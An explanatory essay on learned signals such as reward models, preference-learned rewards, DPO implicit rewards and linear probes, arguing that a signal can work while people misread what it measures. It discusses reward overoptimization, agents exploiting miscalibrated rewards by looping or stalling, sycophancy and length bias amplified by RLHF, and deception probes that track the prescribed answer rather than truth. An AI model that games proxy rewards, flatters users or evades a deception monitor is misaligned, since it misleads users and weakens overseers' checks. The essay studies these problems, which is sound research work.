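# When a learned signal works despite a wrong theory of what it measures

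## How a signal can work when its reading is wrong

A learned signal is a number that a trained model computes and that people use to train another model, choose among its outputs, monitor it or make a decision. Such signals shape much of a chat assistant's behaviour. A separate network scores the assistant's draft answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists several kinds of signal, including outcome reward models, which score a finished answer, and process reward models, which score each step toward it. Some developers use a second language model as a judge, or reward a model for its own certainty or for agreement among its answers.

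Each signal comes with a claim about what it measures. A reward model's score is supposed to measure how good an answer is, and a deception detector's score whether the model is deceiving someone. A method can work for reasons that have little to do with such a claim, as happened in several well-studied cases, so the method's success, which is the usual evidence for the claim, is weaker evidence than it seems. The same survey recommends that evaluators examine the reward mechanism itself as well as the trained model's capability.

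### Signal, use and reading

The *signal* is the number. The *use* is what somebody does with it, such as ranking answers, training a model, raising an alarm or allocating care. The *reading* is the claim about what the number measures, such as "this score is the probability that the statement is true". An employer might pick good job candidates by their intelligence test scores even if the reading "the score reflects general cognitive ability" is false.

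Psychologists address this problem with validity theory, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They adopt the view that validity is a property of an interpretation or use of a score. A rival account, which they treat as complementary, makes validity a property of the instrument. On that account, a thermometer is valid because temperature makes the mercury rise. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from score to claim as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw.

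Their scheme is about benchmark scores, but it also fits learned signals well. Suppose a reward model agrees with human raters on most comparisons that its developers held back from training. If those comparisons are numerous, independent of the model and drawn at random from one source, the result is evidence of how often the model will agree with raters on future comparisons from that source. Concluding that the score measures quality requires at least the further assumption that raters choose by quality, and the model's agreement with them is no evidence for that.

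### Two quantities that agree until they part

A signal's success doesn't prove that people are right about what it measures. In an invented example, a fruit packer wants to sort apples by sweetness from photographs. Tasters compare apples two at a time, and the packer trains a network to give the sweeter apple in each pair a higher score. The training apples, A to D, come from one orchard.

| Apple | Red skin (%) | Sugar (%) |
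|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 11 |
| C | 60 | 14 |
| D | 80 | 15 |
| E, a yellow variety absent from training | 5 | 16 |

Apples A to D make six pairs, and redness and sugar order all six the same way. A network that has learned to measure redness orders every pair correctly, and so does one that has learned to detect some visible trace of sugar. "The score measures sweetness" and "the score measures redness" are *rival readings*, claims about a signal that fit the available data equally well but disagree on other cases. The packer puts C and D in the premium crate, customers come back, and the method works for years. Then apple E arrives, which ranks highest by sugar but lowest by redness.

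Bayes' rule makes the point exact. After a run of successful sorting, the odds between the two readings equal the earlier odds multiplied by

P(success | score measures sugar) / P(success | score measures redness).

Both probabilities are 1 on apples from this orchard, so even a thousand more crates would not change the odds. Success does count against other readings. If the score measured the apple's weight, for example, the crates would probably have gone wrong early on. But only a case like apple E can distinguish between readings that predict the same success.

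Machine learning routinely produces this situation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They retrained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed about equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which check particular behaviours that matter in deployment.

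D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data. In an example of such a conflict, a skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the label, so any predictor that fitted the training data as well as possible would have used it. In an underspecified problem, a sound predictor fits the data as well as an unsound one, and chance partly determines which one training produces.

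### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Several of the cases require terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its choices by trial and reward. The notation below follows the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, with slight simplifications.

- A **policy** gives the probability of each action *a* in a state *s*: π(a | s).
- A **reward** is a number that marks how desirable an action or state is: r(s, a).
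- The **return** adds up the rewards over time, with a discount γ that shrinks later ones: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- The **value** of a state is the expected return from there under the policy: V(s) = E[G | s₀ = s].
- The **advantage** of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average from that state: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking *a* first.
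- The **penalty for drifting** from the starting model is β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ and π_ref is the starting model.

If a policy in some state chooses with equal probability between two actions that both end the episode, one worth 10 on average and the other 6, the state's value is 8 and the actions' advantages are +2 and −2. The best policy always takes the first action, so under it the state's value is 10 and the advantages are 0 and −4. No action can beat the best policy's average, so the optimal advantage is never positive. Its negative is the *regret*, the expected reward that a decision gives up compared with the best one, which is 4 for the second action.

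Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method that goes by the initials RLHF, explains how this picture shrinks for language models. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, the episode usually ends there, and developers usually leave out the discount. A learned reward model, r_θ, takes the place of the fixed reward that a game or a physical environment would supply. For prompts *x* and answers *y*, training then maximizes

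E[r_θ(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less freely it can be optimized for reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Optimizing a proxy hard can lead to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the quantity that matters gets worse.

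### Scores from comparisons

The reward model usually learns from people who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the logistic preference model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two.

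As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter. Scores of 5 and 3 imply the same choice probabilities as 105 and 103. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the fit. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore need not mean that the first answer is better, and the comparisons don't justify treating the score as an absolute grade. The formula also assumes that every answer has a latent strength and that human choices reflect it with some noise. If people choose on another basis, training still produces scores, and those scores may still predict the choices quite well.

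The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N*, which samples N answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this leaves the underlying model unchanged. If the scores are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the first answer wins, and it would still win if every score were cubed. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a reading can be quite wrong about their scale without changing which answer is chosen. A formal theory describes which differences between signals a given use ignores, and best-of-N is its easiest example. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the score measures.

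### Probes and AUROC

Other signals come from inside a model. As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation in the list *h* by a fitted weight from *w*, adds up the results and a fitted constant *b*, and converts the total into a score, σ(w · h + b). Training the probe does not change the model.

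According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes as a diagnostic, to find out what information a linear classifier can recover from a frozen model and where, and later adapted them into safety monitors. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, describes the same shift, through to probes that now monitor for misuse in production, and attributes their appeal to how little extra computation they need, since a probe reuses activations that the model already computes. The claim made for probes grew with this shift, from "this information is present in the activations", which is enough for a diagnostic, to something closer to "the model is deceiving someone now", which a deception alarm needs.

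The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. For example, if a lie detector scores two lies 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest statements 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking runs backwards but still carries information, so reversing the sign of the detector's scores turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9.

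Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a real example of two competing readings with the same structure as the orchard. In a simple game, a language model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fits a linear probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are the same in all of these conversations, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. In conversations with rivals the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly one. For example, if its AUROC for truth is 0.1, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.9.

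### Noise and misreading

A wrong score can come from noise or from a misreading, and the error rate alone does not show which. A *noisy* signal measures the right quantity with random error, while a *misread* signal accurately measures some other quantity. If a sugar meter errs at random, the average of ten measurements lands closer to the truth than one does. Averaging does not correct a misreading, however. Ten photographs of apple E, put through a network that measures redness, give ten low scores and an equally low average.

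The misread signal can still be the more useful of the two. If the meter's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the meter will wrongly rank apple A above apple B more than a third of the time, which the redness score never does.

Test designers use "reliability" to mean freedom from noise. A chapter from the National Academies Press explains it as the stability or reproducibility of a test's results, so a student who takes a reliable test twice gets nearly the same score. Learned signals can be very reliable in this sense. When Khatri trained 768 probes and varied the batch size and numerical precision at which the underlying language models ran, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications at the end of the prompt changed. This is good evidence that rounding error will not disrupt a probe on a fixed input, but it doesn't show whether the probe detects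 the property it is named for.

Disagreement between models can reveal a misreading that repetition misses. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) fitted two linear models of air temperature to different, partly overlapping sets of chemical sensors. The models had similar error and calibration, including on data from a later period, and were about equally robust to added input noise. Yet the gap between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature, which random error would not produce. Žliobaitė concludes that such outputs are predictive proxies, not measurements, though they may be highly effective for prediction, ranking or decision support. The study used one dataset and two deliberately different models, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Agreement would have shown less, because a dozen networks from the packer's orchard might all measure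 redness and agree perfectly.

### Three changes that can expose a misreading

Misreading a signal may do no harm for a long time while the method works. New data can change that, as apple E did, when the cases on which people use the signal differ from those on which they fitted or checked it. This difference is called distribution shift.

*Stronger optimization* can break the link between redness and sweetness even if no new variety of apple appears. Once growers learn that the score sets their pay, they may lay reflective foil under the trees to redden the skin. The more a high score is worth to them, the more red but unsweet fruit the packer will see at the top of the ranking.

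*A new use* can make the score fail even when the fruit stays the same. Suppose a juice maker wants to pay by sugar content, so the packer treats differences in the score as differences in sugar. From A to D, redness rises in equal steps of 20 points, while sugar rises by 1, then 3, then 1. Because the score tracks redness, it gives wrong prices for the same four apples it sorted correctly.

The cases that follow are reward functions learned from preferences, chat reward models, value networks, process reward models, truth and deception probes, random rewards in mathematical training, and medical risk scores. In each case, researchers have evidence about both how well the signal worked for its purpose and what it measured. Together, the cases cover training, selection, monitoring and the allocation of care.

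## Reward functions learned from preferences that measure regret

In games and simulated worlds, people can teach an agent by comparing short clips of its behaviour. A network learns to score each step so that the preferred clip tends to have the higher total, and the agent then trains to maximise its total score. Developers call the learned function a reward function, meaning that it measures how desirable each step is in itself. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that the network has instead learned an approximation of the optimal advantage, the negative of regret. They say this explains why the method works so well despite a poor theory of how people choose, and that it also predicts some of the method's failures.

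### What people compare

The usual reading depends on an assumption about the people. It holds that they choose by a clip's *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σr₁ − Σr₂).

Here Σr₁ is the total reward in clip 1, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people choose by regret instead:

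P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁) = σ(ΣA⋆₁ − ΣA⋆₂),

where A⋆ is the advantage under the best policy. If every action has one certain outcome, a clip's regret is V⋆(start) − (Σr + V⋆(end)): the value available at the start, less the reward collected and the value still available at the end.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. But the first clip has a regret of 0 because neither step is wasted, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent has used two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance. The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket that wins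 has a high partial return, but it has a positive regret because it was still a bad decision.

To find out which model fits people better, the 2022 study recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. Each step has a reward of −1 or −2, depending on the road surface. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured each model by its average loss on these preferences, using the same loss that trains a reward model. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while partial return gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

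Regret predicts people's choices better, but only modestly. Those losses correspond to a typical probability of about 54% for the actual choice under partial return and 57% under regret, so both models failed to predict a good deal of what people did. The data also come from one map, where every move had a certain outcome. Under that condition, regret is identical to the change in expected return, which takes into account where a clip ends up even when that was due to luck. The delivery data therefore show that people care about more than the reward inside the clip, but can't show whether they judge the decision or its expected result.

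Some researchers also doubt that people know enough to judge regret, which requires a sense of the best behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, in which people only need to understand what would happen under the policy they are evaluating.

The case is puzzling because the wrong model, partial return, still worked. When Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from the human data, both models led to near-optimal driving if the training set was large enough, although the regret model needed fewer preferences. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve partial return's performance, and without them it did worse than random driving.

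### What the network learns

The two models have the same form. If g is the score of a single step, both can be written as

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σg₁ − Σg₂),

with g = r under partial return and g = A⋆ under regret. Training adjusts g to lower the same loss in either case, and nothing in the calculation depends on what anyone calls g. If people choose by summed reward, the true reward fits best. If they choose by regret, the optimal advantage fits best, because setting g = A⋆ reproduces exactly the probabilities with which they choose, and no other probabilities give a lower expected loss.

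The two clips in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to the score of every step raises both totals equally and changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore leave this constant undetermined, and it eventually causes trouble.

### Why the mistake can be harmless

Suppose that people choose by regret, the fit is perfect, and a developer uses A⋆ as though it were the reward. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. The agent can therefore never collect more than 0, and it can collect exactly 0 by always taking a best action. Every state now has a value of 0, so the value of an action is just its immediate payoff:

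Q(s, a) = A⋆(s, a) + γ · 0 = A⋆(s, a).

The best actions under this reward are those with A⋆ = 0, the same as under the true reward, so the mistake doesn't change what the agent should do. The mistake also makes the discount γ irrelevant, because every later state is worth 0.

The mistake also speeds up learning, for a reason researchers had understood since the 1990s. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Its safe method assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

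If the potential is the optimal value V⋆, the shaped reward becomes r + γV⋆(s′) − V⋆(s). Its expected value for a given action is Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s), the optimal advantage A⋆. So an agent that trains on A⋆ is training on the true reward with the most helpful shaping possible. It doesn't have to discover an action's distant consequences, because the immediate reward already includes them. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another way to see the benefit, by showing that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that started with the potential added to its value estimates.

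Knox and colleagues checked this with a standard learning algorithm in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, small worlds of square cells like the delivery game. The algorithm learned faster from the exact advantage than from the true reward. Its speed was in between when it used an advantage function learned from 100,000 simulated preferences. However, anyone who knows what the function measures can skip this training and simply choose the action with the highest score in each state.

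### Loops that never end, or end too soon

The proof requires the highest score in every state to be exactly 0, and a learned function may not meet this requirement. In the earlier task, where each step has a reward of −1, an agent that steps away from the goal and back again gets advantages of −2 and 0, for a total of −2. If training happens to add 1.1 to the score of every step, which the preferences can't rule out, the loop's total becomes −2 + 2.2 = +0.2. An agent that maximizes its total score will then circle forever, because each lap increases the total.

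The opposite error matters in a task where the best policy is to keep going forever. Each step of the ideal circuit has an advantage of 0. If that circuit has two steps and a learned function scores each at −0.1, every lap adds up to −0.2. If every other loop also has a negative total, the agent will end the episode to stop the losses.

Potential-based shaping cannot do this. Without discounting, differences in potential cancel around any loop and leave its total reward unchanged, while the stray constant adds up with each step. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes a proof that any other addition to the reward, except one that only rescales it, may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

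The same faulty scores can still lead to good decisions. In the first example, a step toward the goal scores 1.1 and a step away scores −0.9, so an agent that takes the highest-scoring action goes straight to the goal. The constant causes harm only when the agent adds up scores over time, as it would with rewards.

Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters in 90 small gridworlds. In 60 of them the best policy eventually ends the episode, and in the other 30 it never does. They learned advantage functions from simulated regret-based preferences, varying the number of preferences, the length of the clips and the presence of noise, for 1,080 runs in all. In each run, they compared taking the highest-scoring action with treating the scores as rewards. They predicted that treating scores as rewards would do worse in tasks that ought to end if the most valuable loop had a positive total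 score, and worse in tasks that ought to continue if that total was negative. In the other combinations the error pushes the agent the right way, and treating scores as rewards should do as well or better.

The two uses performed differently in only 75 runs, and the prediction held in 73 of them. In the other two, both uses came close to the best possible result. The prediction came from an analysis of 90 small gridworlds, apparently the same ones used in these runs, so this test is less independent than one on new gridworlds would be. The reasoning behind the prediction is simple arithmetic, though. The sign of the loops is harder to predict, because the researchers did not establish what determines it.

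Developers can partly fix this by extending clips that end early with extra steps, each with a reward fixed at 0. Two clips of equal length may then contain different numbers of real steps, so a constant added to the reward for each real step no longer cancels. In 30 gridworlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, especially with more training data, but not always all the way to 0. Subtracting each state's highest score by hand works better. In the 90 gridworlds, it removed all difference between the two uses. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because it could change the best policy if people had actually chosen by partial return.

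### When the doors swap

Even a perfect advantage function can fail if the world changes. For example, a corridor might have a left door, L, to a room worth 10 and a right door, R, to a room worth 4. The best an agent can do from the corridor is 10, so the advantages are 0 for L and −6 for R. An agent trained on either the advantages or the true reward chooses L. If someone then swaps the doors' destinations and the agent retrains on the old advantages, it still chooses L, which now leads to the room worth 4.

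| Signal | Score for L after the swap | Score for R after the swap | Choice | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored advantages | 0 | −6 | L | 4 |
| True reward | 4 | 10 | R | 10 |

The true reward depends on which room the agent reaches, so it is still correct when the doors lead elsewhere. The advantage is attached to each door and is based on where that door led before the swap. More training on the stored advantages only makes the agent more confident in L. Preferences collected after the swap would correct the error.

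*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines a learned reward as *disentangled* from a set of dynamics (the rules for what each action leads to) if it produces the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. According to a theorem in *f-IRL* (2020), a reward that is disentangled from every possible dynamics must depend on the state alone. The advantage lacks this property because it also depends on the action.

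The optimal value V⋆ depends only on the state, but using it as a reward can still be disastrous, even if nothing in the world changes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with reward −1, and from the intermediate state it can reach a goal with reward M, after which it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state for any length of time.

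If M = 20 and the agent's attempts to leave the common state succeed once in a hundred steps, the best policy earns about 0.19 per step on average. A learned reward might be correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because people value getting there. Under that learned reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, while pursuing the goal earns only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

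*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the rewards collected plus the value they expect from its final state. If they do, and each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard preference-learning method, when it fits a reward to states, learns the value function plus a constant. Using the value function as a reward gives the agent more reward each time it revisits a high-value state, whereas using the advantage penalizes every wasted step.

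Marklund and colleagues cite an example from the Atari experiments in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

### The same code for chatbots

Chatbot training usually treats each answer as a complete episode. This ignores later turns of the conversation, which amounts to setting the discount γ to 0. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify for a chatbot that holds long conversations. Suppose a user asks a vague question, and one answer guesses at the meaning while another asks what the user wants. If the score is an immediate reward, a method that ignores later turns gives the second answer no credit for the better conversation it makes possible.

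The regret reading removes the problem because, if raters choose by regret, the score is an advantage and already includes the effect on later turns. A chatbot that gives the highest-scoring answer therefore acts well over the whole conversation, and its developers don't need to assume that γ = 0. They also don't need to change their code, since the loss, the learned scores and the preferred answers are the same under both readings. The drift penalty doesn't affect this, because it works the same way whatever the scores mean.

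How developers interpret the scores would matter if they began to add them up over several turns, which might seem a natural next step to someone who thinks the scores are rewards. The comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every score, and in a sum, a positive constant would favour long conversations and a negative one would favour short ones. The reinterpretation is coherent but less well proven, because the evidence that people choose by regret comes from a study that used a van moving on a grid rather than conversations.

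### The implicit reward in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that does not use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023) introduced it. The language model itself implicitly defines a reward, and what that reward measures is similarly ambiguous.

The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, begins with the policy that best balances reward against drift from the starting model:

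π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Two answers to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels when they are compared. DPO can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on preferences directly. The remaining term, β log(π_θ/π_ref), where π_θ is the policy in training, is commonly called the *implicit reward*, as in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025).

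At the optimum, however, this term equals the reward minus β log Z(x), where β log Z(x) is the best value obtainable from the prompt after subtracting the drift penalty. The term is therefore an advantage, which is a reward minus a value. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes DPO as fitting an optimal advantage that is labeled an immediate reward.

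For example, suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, β is 1, and the true rewards are 2 and 0. The best policy then chooses the first answer 88% of the time. The implicit rewards are +0.57 and −1.43, so the gap is still 2, but both are 1.43 lower than the true rewards. The drift penalty changes the definition of value, so the ceiling of 0 from the earlier proof doesn't apply and the first implicit reward can be positive.

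The distinction matters more when researchers split the implicit reward among tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that in this setting each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, so in principle either can be recovered from the other. Chance doesn't affect the result of choosing a token either, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. But a trained model differs from the ideal one in the proof. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) warns that a token can have a high probability without deserving a high reward, particularly when the policy is poorly trained. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward moved toward its final order during training, but the top fifth overlapped only partly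 with the final top fifth, so a claim about which tokens earned the reward depends on when the reward is measured.

Some newer methods deliberately start from regret. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) replaces the advantage in the regret model with the policy's log-probability, and so learns a policy without a reward function. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on that approach. For language models, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives a regret with two parts. One is the DPO term, and the other, which DPO leaves out, accounts for how the model that wrote the training answers would have continued.

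RePO, a method based on the theory that people judge by regret, beat DPO on most tests. With a model of 4 billion parameters, it solved 65.5% of problems on the mathematics benchmark MATH, compared with 56.7% for DPO. These results are good evidence for the method but weak evidence for the theory, because the data contained little or no human judgement. The mathematical preferences came from checking which answers were correct, and the chat data were synthetic. KTO, a rival method based on a psychological theory in which losses weigh more than gains, also beat DPO on most of these tests, with similar gains. It scored 67.4% on MATH with the same model and led RePO on one of the three chat benchmarks at both model sizes.

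### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to do this in the delivery game. They first showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. People's choices clearly shifted to follow whichever measure they saw, but in practice nobody could show these numbers without already knowing the true reward.

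Next, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group. The training worked within the same game. In a different game, people who had learned partial return still used it more than untrained people did, while training in regret had no measurable effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. Regret training also had less room to help, because untrained people already fitted the regret model better than the group trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

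The easiest method was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" caused a small but statistically significant shift toward partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not shift preferences significantly toward regret. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to elicit the change in expected return shifted preferences significantly toward regret. What a preference measures therefore depends partly on the wording, and designers can't yet reliably predict the effect of a new wording.

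Training people to choose by partial return in the original game made the standard assumption more accurate, but the reward functions that the standard method learned from their choices led to worse driving than those learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the difference in partial return between two clips of equal length, so choices based only on partial return can't reveal that constant. In a game that can end, the constant can determine whether the van should head for its destination or keep driving.

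## Chat reward models read as measures of answer quality

Developers of chat assistants usually treat a reward model's score as a measure of how good an answer is. The regret interpretation changes what "good" means, but it still assumes that raters judge an answer by its value to the user. A more ordinary problem is that the score may partly measure an answer's length, confident tone or agreement with the user. Developers also tend to assume that a reward model that agrees with raters more often will train a better assistant, but this can be wrong.

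### How length, tone and agreement enter the score

Any feature that is more common among chosen answers helps a reward model predict what raters choose, whether or not it was the reason for the choice. If raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time, a model that scores the longer answer 0.41 points higher has a loss of 0.67, slightly better than the 0.69 from guessing. Raters may like length itself, or longer answers may contain more of what they want, and the comparisons may fit both explanations.

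Confidence can similarly raise the score, since a rater who can't check a fact may find a firm answer more convincing than a hedged one. Agreement with the user can raise it in at least two ways. Raters may choose the answer that feels more supportive, or share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches their own belief.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such choices produce a reward for agreeing with a false belief. For a given prompt, let p be the chance that raters prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correcting one. Their measure of bias is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

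B = E[log(p / (1 − p))].

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds that a rater chooses one answer over another equal the first answer's score minus the second's. If the formula fits the raters, agreeing answers therefore get a higher average score exactly when B is above zero.

This depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as how often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are +0.41 nine times and −4.60 once, so B is about −0.09 and the reward is slightly higher for correction. B can also be positive for users on opposite sides of the same question, so a dataset that covers both sides equally can still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

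### Rewarding length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They used 7-billion-parameter language models and three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open-ended questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD consists of synthetic conversations. For each set, they trained a reward model, then used it to train an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

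They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of judges simulated with language models compared each trained assistant's answers with those of the model it started from.

| Comparisons | Average length before and after normal training (tokens) | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length reward | Share of the learned reward's gain not due to length |
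|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 58% | 56% | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 58% | 59% | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 63% | 64% | 27% |

Different rewards can produce equally popular assistants, so the similar win rates don't prove that the learned reward measured only length. The last column is more direct evidence. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. On Stack, more than half of the gain came from something other than length, probably in part because the answers were already close to the length limit before training.

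The simulated judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the win rate was 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the assistants trained on the length formula. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the length-trained assistants' win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the assistant had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, the crude length score worked because much of the answers' quality came from the starting model and the penalty.

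The reward models also relied on length. The WebGPT reward model ranked 61.5% of test pairs correctly. After the researchers balanced its training data so that chosen answers no longer tended to be longer, it ranked 52.6% correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

### What has changed since 2023

Developers responded by curating their data to remove the preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models: four at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Several of the newer models preferred shorter answers, the opposite of the bias that Singhal and colleagues found.

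The test used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being less correct. Each problem came with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184) and a wordy correct answer (477). A measure of quality should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. The older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but much better when it was wordy. Several newer models did worse when it was wordy, so a short wrong answer could outscore a long right one. The 2023 result therefore no longer describes strong reward models, but length still affects their scores.

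Fein and colleagues found two known biases in all five models, one toward confident answers and one toward agreement with the user. They also found two biases that were new in reward models, sensitivity to an answer's position in a list and to the writing style of particular language models.

| Feature | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer | Flat wrong answers usually outscored hedged wrong ones; hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average |
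| Agreement | Added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward model otherwise got right | The wrong answer came out ahead in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model |
| Position | Moved the correct option around a list | Deviations of 2% to 28% across positions |
| Style | Compared scores with how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others | Correlations of about 0.1 on average, and 0.2 to 0.4 in size for some language models |

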